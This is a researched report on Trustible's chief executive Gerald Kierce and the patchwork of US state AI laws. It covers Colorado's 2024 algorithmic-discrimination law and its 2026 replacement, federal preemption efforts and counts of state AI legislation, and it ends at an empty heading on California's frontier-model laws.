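# Gerald Kierce and Trustible on US state AI laws and the compliance patchwork

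## Who Gerald Kierce is and what Trustible says about state AI laws

Gerald Kierce is the co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a company in Arlington, Virginia, that sells software for AI governance, which means tracking the AI systems an organization uses, assessing their risks and documenting that their use complies with the law. His main advice on US state AI laws is to build governance around requirements that recur across jurisdictions rather than around each statute.

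The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states that have passed their own laws disagree on which systems to cover, what to call them and what companies must do about them. A company that hires, lends or sells insurance in several states can therefore face several sets of rules for one piece of software. People in the field call this the patchwork.

### From tracking legislation to selling AI governance

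Kierce came to AI rules through more than eight years at FiscalNote, which tracks law and policy for clients and describes itself as a provider of "global policy and market intelligence". AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Gerald Kierce*, a speaker biography, lists jobs there in customer success, product marketing and corporate development, and as chief of staff. He finished as vice president and general manager of the AI Solutions division. Before FiscalNote he worked in professional services at the Corporate Executive Board, an advisory firm that is now part of the research company Gartner, and in the communications office of the Meridian International Center. He has degrees in entrepreneurship and political science from the University of Dayton. He knows how companies follow new laws and what they will pay for help with them, but he does not write as a lawyer, so the statute itself is the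 better place to confirm what he or Trustible says it requires.

Kierce founded Trustible in 2023 with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a former machine learning engineer who is its chief technology officer. Trustible's software starts from an AI inventory, a company's record of the AI systems it uses, what each is for and who is responsible for it. *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, says the software identifies likely risks for each use, recommends ways to reduce them and guides staff through the review step by step. In *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), Kierce called the product a kind of "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American program that prepares tax returns from users' answers to plain questions.

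Trustible organizes its records by use rather than by model because, as Kierce told CHAI, risk "often depends more on the use case than the model". He contrasted recording an internal company call with recording a patient's conversation with a doctor. The same transcription model could do both. State laws on hiring, lending and insurance similarly attach duties to the decision that a system influences. Organizing records by use fits less well with the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those laws regulate the companies that build the models, regardless of what customers later do with them.

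Trustible's customers are mostly heavily regulated organizations. Kierce named health care, insurance and financial services to CHAI. In June 2026 he was on a conference program with Sophia Toomey, who manages AI governance at the defense and technology company Leidos, to explain how Leidos built its governance program. This suggests that Leidos is also a customer. Carahsoft's *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One* pitches the inventory, risk classification and impact assessments to public agencies. Trustible is still a small company. *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025), written for Arlington's economic development agency, reports that the company raised that amount in seed funding in June 2025 and planned to double its staff in Arlington.

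Trustible earns money when companies need help with AI rules, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't refute them. The company has been open about this connection from the start. Its launch press release cited an Accenture report in which 77% of surveyed enterprises called future AI regulation a top priority and only 6% had responsible AI governance in place, and offered Trustible's software as the way to close the gap. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts spending of $492 million on AI governance in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030, with fragmented regulation as a main cause. Trustible is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its *Careers* page describes the company as legally committed to both financial performance and "societal responsibility". That status lets its directors weigh more than financial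 returns, though its revenue still comes from helping companies with AI rules.

Some of Kierce's claims about the benefits of governance need checking. He told CHAI that organizations with structured governance often "dramatically increase" the number of AI uses they deploy, but he gave no figures. Two years earlier, in RAI Institute's *Leaders in Responsible AI* (2024), he cited a Gartner report that 46% of organizations with AI governance frameworks had seen revenue rise and 30% had seen costs fall. He didn't compare them with organizations that lacked a framework, so the figures aren't evidence that governance made the difference. He may still be right, since a hospital that knows how to approve an AI tool will probably approve more of them than one that has to debate how to handle each request.

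### Whose words are whose

Kierce speaks for himself in three interviews. The earliest, from March 2024, is with the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit membership organization. In it he gave three reasons for AI governance: it is good business, "Regulations will require it" and it is the right thing to do. He was thinking mainly of the European Union's AI Act, and warned that organizations that waited would pay more to retrofit compliance later. The CHAI interview appeared on March 18, 2026. Trustible belongs to both organizations, and the interviewers ask friendly questions without pressing Kierce on weak points. No particular state law comes up in either interview.

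Kierce's interview with Unite.AI, a news site about AI, is the one to read for his views on state law. It seems to date from about mid-February 2026, close to the funding news of two other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Opaque raises $24M at $300M valuation for ‘confidential AI’ platform* (2026) appeared on February 12, and Ismail (2026) reported the other round in *Saudi cybersecurity startup Solidrange raises $2.4mn seed round* on February 16. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, so anything Kierce said about Colorado in February concerned the old law.

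The CHAI interview labels each answer with its speaker's initials, and the two founders make different points. Gamino-Cheong, for instance, said that customers often already have privacy and security safeguards without recognizing them as such, so a list of twenty feared risks may shrink to two or three.

The issues of the company's newsletter from January to June 2025 all carry the byline Trustible, and the sign-off is from the "Trustible team". Reletter's *The Trustible AI Newsletter*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists the company, Gamino-Cheong, Tanner Bokor and John Hopkins-Gillispie as the writers, but not Kierce. Trustible states most of its policy positions in the short verdicts that end many items, under the words "Our Take". One of them, in Trustible's *Moratorium on AI would have a negative impact on AI adoption* (2025), opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from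 regulating AI. Kierce runs the company and may well agree, but quoting the position as his would credit him with an argument he has not made under his own name.

### The legal terms, through one hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain with stores in Colorado buys a program that scores job applications, and its recruiters interview only the applicants with the highest scores.

The vendor that built the program is the developer. The chain is the deployer, because it uses the program on real applicants. Choosing whom to interview is a consequential decision, meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Laws of this type would not cover a second program that the chain bought from the same vendor to book meeting rooms, because booking rooms involves no consequential decision. A company that substantially modifies an AI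 system also counts as a developer, so a chain that rebuilt the scoring around its own past hiring records could take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* plainly describes how duties differ by role under broad state AI bills, although the institute is a free-market think tank that opposes such laws. Under these bills, a deployer must write and carry out a risk management plan. For every covered use, it must also complete an impact assessment, which is a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The developer must give its customers the information they need for those documents, monitor its product and keep its own risk management plan. Only some of the bills exempt small businesses.

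The retail chain makes the hiring decision and is responsible for it, but only the vendor knows how it trained the program and on whose applications. If the vendor discloses little, the chain's assessment will lack detail no matter how hard its staff work on it.

Colorado's 2024 law was the first broad US statute on this pattern. When the legislature passed it, IAPP's *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill* explained that both developers and deployers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when using an AI system results in unlawful differences in how a legally protected group is treated or affected. Priebe and Riley (2026) describe in *Colorado’s AI Reset* how the state repealed and replaced the law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect.

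The remaining term, preemption, means that federal law overrides state law. Trustible told its newsletter readers that Congress gets this power from Article VI of the Constitution. If Congress barred states from regulating AI in hiring, the retail chain could stop following Colorado's AI rules, but it would still have to follow federal law on employment discrimination, which covers biased hiring decisions whether a person or a program makes them. Trustible also pointed out that a federal bar would not excuse a company from foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act.

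Presidential and agency statements are weaker than an act of Congress, and the chain would be unwise to treat them as equivalent. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. According to Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025), the order works through federal agencies and conditions on funding and does not itself preempt any state law. The law firm told businesses to keep complying. The following summer, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even Colorado's new, narrower statute. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) treats this as a source of uncertainty for compliance planning, but still advises companies that serve Colorado consumers to start planning now. That seems right, since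 a proposed statement gives an agency's opinion and does not repeal any law.

### Why states have written most US AI law

Congress has neither set comprehensive AI rules nor forbidden states to set their own. Schmidt, in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, attributes the rise of state regulation to the lack of a comprehensive federal law. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that Congress twice declined to block state AI laws, once after a Senate vote of 99 to 1. States already regulate employment, insurance and consumer protection, so a rule about hiring software is a modest extension of that work.

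In May 2025, Trustible judged that Congress was unlikely to regulate AI in the coming years. That prediction has held up so far, although Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, that year.

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in its *Weekly Updates* that state AI legislation stalled in early 2026 because of federal pressure and industry opposition. By September, the Commerce Department had missed its deadlines under the federal campaign, and the administration had filed no lawsuits against states. By then, MultiState regarded the states as the country's primary AI policymakers.

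The retail chain therefore faces duties that take effect at different times and cover different stages of employment. Starting in January 2027, Colorado will require employers to give notice when they use automated decision-making technology in hiring. Starting in October 2027, Connecticut will require them to disclose AI use to applicants. California's new "No Robo Bosses Act" requires human review before an AI-driven dismissal.

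More state AI laws are likely to follow. In the November 2026 elections, more than 500 state legislative seats changed hands and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. MultiState expects these results to lead to stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland. In Texas, lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI bills by November 20 for the session that opens on January 12, 2027.

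## Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to look for discrimination by their AI systems before anyone complained. The law that replaced it in May 2026 mainly gives people notice of automated decisions and a way to challenge them afterwards. Trustible commented on the 2024 law soon after the governor signed it, and again a year later, when legislators were trying to weaken it.

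### What the 2024 law required

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* on May 17, 2024. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty covered only high-risk AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. The bar for a substantial factor was low, since the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be able to change the result. The scores that the retail chain's recruiters use would count, even though a recruiter makes the final choice.

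Most of the law set out companies' duties. The vendor of the scoring program had to give the chain documents describing the types of training data, the program's known limits, how the vendor had tested it for discrimination and how staff should monitor it. The chain had to run a risk-management program that set out who would look for discrimination risks and how they would reduce them. It also had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the scoring program. The assessment covered the scoring program's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance and monitoring, any risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. The chain also had to check once a year that the scoring program was not discriminating.

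Applicants would have learned about the program before it affected a decision. Rejected applicants would also have received the main reasons, including how much the program contributed and what data it used. They could then have corrected errors and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

If the chain discovered that the program had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The vendor had the same deadline to notify the attorney general and its other known customers after learning of the problem from its own testing or a credible customer report. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to use reasonable care and give applicants the required notices.

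Only the attorney general could enforce the law. It made each violation a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's Consumer Protection Act instead of setting its own fine. Arnold & Porter puts the maximum fine under that act at $20,000 per violation.

A company that met the law's specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. A company had a separate defense if it discovered its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and was following a recognized risk framework. The law named the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and also accepted equivalent frameworks.

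Trustible overstated this protection in 2025 when it wrote that adopting either framework "shows presumptive compliance". Adopting a framework helped to show that a risk program was reasonable, but it did not create the presumption. It was also only half of what the defense required, so a company that followed NIST's framework but left the attorney general to find its violation could not have used the defense.

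### When a gap in results is unlawful

Suppose the chain's program approves 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants for interviews. That gap would be a good reason to investigate, but the attorney general would have had to show more to prove a violation, because the 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact.

With 20 men and 20 women, the gap amounts to four people, and chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 of each, chance is no longer a believable explanation, and the next step is to find out why the scores differ. The program might mark applicants down for gaps in their work history. That would lower the scores of women who had left work to raise children, though the gaps reveal little about whether they can stock shelves, and the chain would struggle to defend it. If the job is driving a forklift and fewer of the women hold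 a forklift license, the chain has a much better case, unless another way of choosing drivers would work as well and exclude fewer women. Even if approval rates were equal, the program could still reject particular applicants because of their sex.

### Whether discrimination by AI needs its own duty

The best argument for a separate duty is that a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, not the 50% and 30% figures, and without a notice she may not know that a program scored her. Ordinary discrimination law relies heavily on people like her to complain after the harm is done. The chain has everyone's results and can compare them in an afternoon.

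The vendor should also share the duty. The chain cannot check the program properly without the vendor's knowledge of it, which the 2024 law required the vendor to share. The law's reporting rule would also have informed all the vendor's other customers of a problem one customer found, which a lawsuit against a single employer may never do.

Opponents could answer that the 2024 law covered only treatment and effects that were already unlawful, yet required companies to pay for programs, assessments and public statements to prevent them. *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in Colorado because of the law.

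Polis had his own reservations about the law. After signing it, he called a special legislative session on it and then convened a working group to rewrite it. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), he also publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Forty attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium.

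The Justice Department raised a constitutional objection in April 2026, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against the law. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports the department's argument that the disclosure duties compelled speech and the discrimination duties forced companies to take race and sex into account. The second objection points to a real difficulty, since a company that adjusts its scoring to close a gap between men and women may end up treating individual applicants differently because of their sex. The law also exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity, which made it easier to challenge.

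The claim that existing law is enough seems weakest on detecting discrimination. Liability gives a company a reason to test its program only if somebody is likely to find the problem, and the people best placed to sue usually can't find it. The cost objection is harder to judge because the law never took effect, so nobody measured what compliance cost or whether companies left. A narrower duty to test results and pass on the vendor's findings might have kept most of the benefit with much less paperwork.

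### Trustible's two readings

Trustible's *The era of AI regulation* (2024) appeared within weeks of the signing. It called Colorado's law the first comprehensive state AI law and said "the first domino has fallen". It said other states could now follow Colorado's model or "pave their own way" without the pressure of going first. The newsletter paired Colorado's law with the EU's AI Act, which had just cleared its last procedural hurdle, and concluded that the legal foundation for AI regulation was in place. The next item announced a Trustible product that compares a company's AI policy with new laws and standards.

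By spring 2025 the company's tone had changed. Trustible's *A unified standard for AI Agent interactions* (2025) went through SB 25-318, a bill that Colorado legislators had introduced on April 28 to amend the 2024 law. The bill would have:

- delayed enforcement to January 1, 2027;
- removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to alert the attorney general to discrimination;
- limited algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing anti-discrimination law;
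- replaced the 50-employee exemption with one that changed in stages;
- restricted the defense for companies that fix their own violations, by requiring a fix within seven days and fewer than 1,000 affected consumers.

The main change was removing the duty of reasonable care. The new definition of algorithmic discrimination changed less than it might seem, since the 2024 text already contained the word "unlawful". The tighter defense, by contrast, would have made things harder for companies.

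The same issue covered the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). Its sponsors had already replaced a broad first version, HB 1709, with a slimmer bill, HB 149, which the Texas House had just passed with further amendments. The amendments exempted insurers already covered by other discrimination law, removed consumers' right to appeal adverse AI decisions, and added a ban on systems that imitate a minor in sexual conversations. Trustible concluded that the changes in both states reflected a "growing desire to narrow the impact of AI rules on AI innovation".

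That wording implied that Colorado's changes had happened. SB 25-318 was only a proposal, and it failed. Legislators also couldn't agree on substantive changes in the August 2025 special session, so they only moved the law's starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

### What replaced the law

Polis's working group proposed a new framework in March 2026, and he signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described its support as broad and bipartisan. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a lead sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. The new law includes three ideas from the failed 2025 bill: the January 1, 2027 date, the end of the reasonable-care duty and the reliance on existing discrimination law.

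| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Vendor's documents | Include discrimination testing and data governance | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limits, instructions |
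| Notice before a decision | Required, with a description of the system | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Not required |
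| Chance to fix a violation | Defense for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognized framework | 60 days after a notice, if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible; ends in 2030 |
| Small deployers | Partly exempt below 50 employees | No exemption by size |

The new law imposes lighter duties, but in some ways it covers more. It applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), defined as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. An old rules-based scoring tool can qualify even if it isn't usually called AI. The output must "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the law binds organizations of any size, including nonprofits.

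The new law covers much less of what hospitals do than the 2024 law did. Health-care organizations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of it except in employment decisions, although they owe patients a general notice and some disclosures about financial assistance. The new law covers slightly more of what insurers do. The 2024 law treated insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as fully compliant, but the new law does so only for their insurance business, so it still covers their hiring. Health care and insurance are two of the three industries that Kierce named as Trustible's main customers, and for many of these customers the law will matter mainly for hiring.

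If the retail chain's program leads to unlawful discrimination, SB 26-189 also requires a court to divide fault between the chain and its vendor according to each company's part in it. The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or contracted for. A contract clause that shifts one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other is void.

The attorney general is still the only enforcer of the new notice and review duties, and does not have to offer a chance to fix knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and education across the state, so rejected applicants may monitor the chain more actively than the state does.

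### The draft rules

The law leaves important details to rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) treats the law's start as conditional on finishing those rules, but the signed text contains no such condition.

The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) on August 11, 2026. SB 26-189 requires an explanation of the decision and the technology's role in it. The draft would restore a requirement that the legislature had left out, which is to also give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome in specific terms. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough, and if a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant pays a larger deposit because of a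 risk score of 82 out of 100.

The draft also offered two tests for "materially influence". Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the company rebut the presumption. Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged that the second would make it easier for companies to escape the law. The attorney general chose the second test in a revised draft of October 6.

Businesses still objected to the revised test. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that it confuses correlation with causation. The test presumes that an output about a person influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. A recruiter who reads an application carefully and happens to agree with the score would therefore trigger the presumption,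 but the chain could rebut it with records showing that the recruiter reviewed substantial information independently. Requiring the chain to produce these records seems fair because only the chain would have them.

The Chamber has a better case on timing. Businesses had already asked for more time, and Weiser's department had replied in the letter accompanying the October draft that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that this promise does not bind the department later. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, because companies would otherwise see the final text only shortly before January 1. Crenshaw also objected to a rule requiring companies to name each source of personal data, down to individual data brokers, and to track their vendors' sources.

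At the hearing on October 26, technology and banking groups pressed for changes, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports, while EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General promised on the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page to consider every comment received by that day when writing the final version. Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

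The final rules may also revive the xAI lawsuit. Under an April 27, 2026 order, xAI agreed to hold its request to block the law until the 28-day period after Colorado adopts final rules, whether for the old law or its replacement. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot because it removed many of the provisions xAI challenged.

### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

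The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published its proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, months after the president criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination in an executive order. In the statement, the FTC claimed that Colorado's original law required companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that the new law "poses many of the same concerns".

As Arnold & Porter explain the reasoning, a developer that fears liability in Colorado may quietly alter its model's outputs, which would deceive customers who expect accurate ones. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. On this view, Colorado's liability rules push developers toward breaking federal law, so federal law may override those rules.

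The argument looks weaker against the new law than against the old one. SB 26-189 contains no duty to adjust a model. It confirms that discrimination law still applies when a company uses software, and it protects developers from liability for uses they did not intend. A developer could also address much of the FTC's concern by disclosing the changes it makes.

### How Trustible's readings held up

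Other states did not copy Colorado, so "first domino" was a poor description if it meant that they would. Virginia's legislature passed an AI bill, but the governor vetoed it in March 2025 as burdensome. Texas enacted TRAIGA, which requires intent to discriminate, so a vendor whose program produced the 50% and 30% rates by accident would not violate it. Connecticut's 2026 act concentrates on employment. It stops employers from using automation as an excuse for discrimination and lets courts give credit for bias testing, which encourages the checks that Colorado had planned to require. California adopted rules on ADMT under its privacy law, and Colorado then abandoned its own model.

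Trustible allowed for states going their own way, and they did. But its prediction was almost certain to be right, because it covered both states following Colorado and states not following it. Only the simpler part of Colorado's 2024 law has lasted: telling people about an automated decision, explaining a bad outcome and offering a human review.

Trustible's 2025 reading was much better. The company had only two bills to go on, one just introduced and another that had passed one chamber, yet Colorado's repeal a year later went further than the proposal Trustible had described. The reading also deserves some credit because it ran against the company's interests. Trustible's software helps customers produce risk programs and impact assessments, so the company had no commercial reason to announce that states were losing interest in requiring them.

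It holds for broad duties to prevent discrimination but not for state AI law in general. In the same session in which Colorado narrowed its AI law, it passed a new one on chatbot safety, and Connecticut's act added rules on chatbots and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. Comments by Trustible on SB 26-189, which Colorado companies must follow from January, are hard to find, so neither reading should be treated as Trustible's view of that law.

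## How fragmented state AI laws are and whether Congress should override them

State AI laws are less fragmented than one might expect from the number of bills, but a company that uses AI on applicants, customers or patients in many states still has to follow rules that differ by state. Congress has debated overriding state AI laws since May 2025. The main proposals have narrowed from a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI rules to limits on what states can require of frontier developers. Trustible opposed the ban.

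### Trustible's argument against a ten-year freeze

On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. Eight days later, Trustible wrote in its newsletter that it expected the moratorium to override Colorado's 2024 AI law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized copying. Its main objection was that the moratorium would hurt the industry it was meant to help.

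Trustible argued that blocking state AI laws would leave the public without adequate safeguards, because Congress was unlikely to regulate AI in the coming years. People would then trust AI even less, it argued, and adoption would suffer. As evidence of existing distrust, it cited the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll, in which 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Trustible also said that most enterprises prefer regulation because it clarifies their liability.

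The argument is weakest where it links distrust to adoption. The poll asked how people want companies to behave, and people often use products they distrust. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, cites a report that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 500 million to more than 900 million in about a year. An employer may be more cautious than someone using a chatbot at home, but such growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust alone holds people back.

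Trustible gave no source for its claim about what enterprises prefer, and it had a commercial reason to believe the claim. Its report from a privacy conference, published four weeks earlier, complicates the claim. Trustible wrote there that regulation was not the main reason most organizations governed AI. Many were writing more policies because regulation was weak or unclear and they feared buying immature or untrustworthy products. This evidence is informal, drawn from conference sessions and conversations at Trustible's booth. If it is right, many companies would have written their own safeguards during a freeze. The freeze might still have slowed adoption, since a company that has to vet every vendor itself will probably buy less.

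Trustible's point about liability is stronger than its single sentence on the subject suggests. A state AI law can specify what would help the retail chain defend against a discrimination claim, as Connecticut's does by giving credit for bias testing. A freeze could have blocked such guidance while leaving the chain exposed to the same claims under ordinary discrimination law. But a state law clarifies liability only if the law itself is clear, and the final rules for Colorado's are still pending.

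### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the moratorium thought the states were about to overregulate a young industry. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, warned in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", pointing to more than 1,000 pending measures. He argued that the public would keep its main protections, because states could still enforce their laws on civil rights, deceptive practices and defective products, and could pass new rules that applied to every technology alike.

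After the moratorium failed, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defended it in *Five Reasons Why Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium*. He argued that its purpose was to move regulation to Congress, where one law could protect all Americans and give companies one market. He blamed some of Europe's difficulty in scaling up technology companies on the lack of such a market. He also rejected the objection that Congress should regulate first and preempt state laws afterwards, arguing that groups that want strict rules have little reason to bargain in Washington while they can win in a sympathetic state legislature, and that a moratorium would force them to negotiate.

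The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) argued in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood. He thought a moratorium would have given regulators time to learn which risks were real. Ng supported bans on harmful uses, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography, but opposed rules on the technology itself. He conceded that ten years was perhaps too long, and suggested a two-year moratorium on only the most problematic proposals.

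Two of the three state bills Ng criticized weaken his case for a moratorium, because the states made the corrections he wanted without one. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047 when Ng complained about it, and Texas legislators had cut back the first version of TRAIGA before passing it. New York, however, later enacted the third bill, the RAISE Act.

Castro described a race in which strict states act first and others copy them to avoid fragmentation. If that happened, companies would face strict but fairly uniform rules. His complaint would then be about strictness, and a single federal law could be just as strict. His argument about expertise is stronger, since the few specialists who understand these systems cannot advise dozens of legislatures at once.

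His bargaining argument is plausible, but people would lose state protections first, with no guarantee of federal ones later. Congress could avoid that risk by overriding state law in the same statute that replaces it.

### Bills, laws and duties

Thierer's 1,000 measures were bills, and most bills never become law. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counted 136 AI-related laws that states enacted that year. Of these, 110 placed no mandate on private developers or deployers. (MultiState gives that share as 69%, but 110 of 136 is 81%.) *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives a much narrower count.

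| Count | What it covers | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws with duties for private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All AI-related measures, 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| Gluck and colleagues | Measures likely to affect private companies, 2025 to October | 210 | 11, with 9 awaiting a governor's decision | Not counted separately |
| Hayden | AI-related laws, 2023 to 2025 | Not counted | 276 | 33, in 12 states |

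By MultiState's figures, only about 2% of the AI bills introduced in 2025 became laws that place duties on private companies. The trackers' totals differ mainly because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState counts bills on study committees, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues leave out criminal statutes, election rules and bills that mention AI only in passing, but they include rules for government agencies that would probably affect vendors. The numbers have kept rising, and Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reported more than 1,500 bills under consideration by June 2026.

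Critics of preemption use figures like these to argue that the patchwork is mostly a talking point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had described fifty states "going in fifty different directions". Hayden replied that the states have much the same concerns, such as transparency, child safety and human control over important decisions. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the patchwork claim "not grounded in fact". They pointed out that many state laws address narrow harms, such as deepfake pornography and deceptive election material. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) judged the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless.

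They are right about the headline number, but counting laws is a poor way to measure a company's burden. Hayden found 82 laws on deepfakes, and the retail chain could ignore nearly all of them, while one hiring law could affect every job application it receives. States that agree people deserve to know about automated decisions can still define those decisions differently, and the chain has to comply with the definitions. Hayden acknowledges that the definitions vary and does not reject preemption altogether. He prefers a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

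### What reaches an ordinary business

If the retail chain has stores across the country, it must comply with more than the hiring rules in Colorado, Connecticut and California. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to restrict AI-driven hiring decisions, and a 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring tools. Tallies of the state bills passed in 2025 miss several of these rules because they leave out city ordinances, agency rules and older statutes.

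The chain's other uses of AI fall under more states' laws. MultiState reports that Maryland has banned using individual customers' data to set prices since October 1, 2026. California's 2026 laws require 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting 50 or more people, and disclosure of synthetic performers in advertisements. If the chain runs a customer-service chatbot, Maine forbids misleading customers into thinking they are talking to a person, and Utah requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI when a customer asks.

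That makes roughly a dozen sets of rules, far fewer than a thousand but too many to manage from memory. Their requirements also differ. The chain needs a bias audit of the program for New York City and an explanation for a rejected applicant in Denver, and neither can substitute for the other.

Trustible's health-care and insurance customers face a denser patchwork of state laws. MultiState found five laws in 2025 that put duties on deployers in health care, more than in any other group. Hayden counted at least seven states that bar health plans from basing certain coverage decisions solely on an AI tool's recommendation. A national insurer would have to check each state's version, though the basic idea is the same.

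Chatbots are the fastest-growing area of state AI legislation. In R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, Thierer predicted that 2026 would bring a "crazy-quilt of conflicting and confusing chatbot policies". He was right about the volume: Engine, which represents startups, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, and at least a dozen became law. But MultiState found that the companion-chatbot laws in twelve states all include disclosure that the user is talking to AI, a response to suicidal thoughts, and extra protection for minors. The details still differ. Oregon, for instance, requires chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break.

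Nobody has convincingly estimated what the patchwork costs. Thierer, Castro and Ng all treat it as costly, but none of them estimates what a business spends. A useful estimate would compare the cost of following several different state laws with that of following one equally strict federal law. Adding up a company's compliance bills would mix the cost of fragmentation with the cost of having any rules at all. Small companies probably suffer most from fragmentation, since reading a new statute takes about as long for a firm of 20 people as for one of 20,000.

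### California's frontier-model laws

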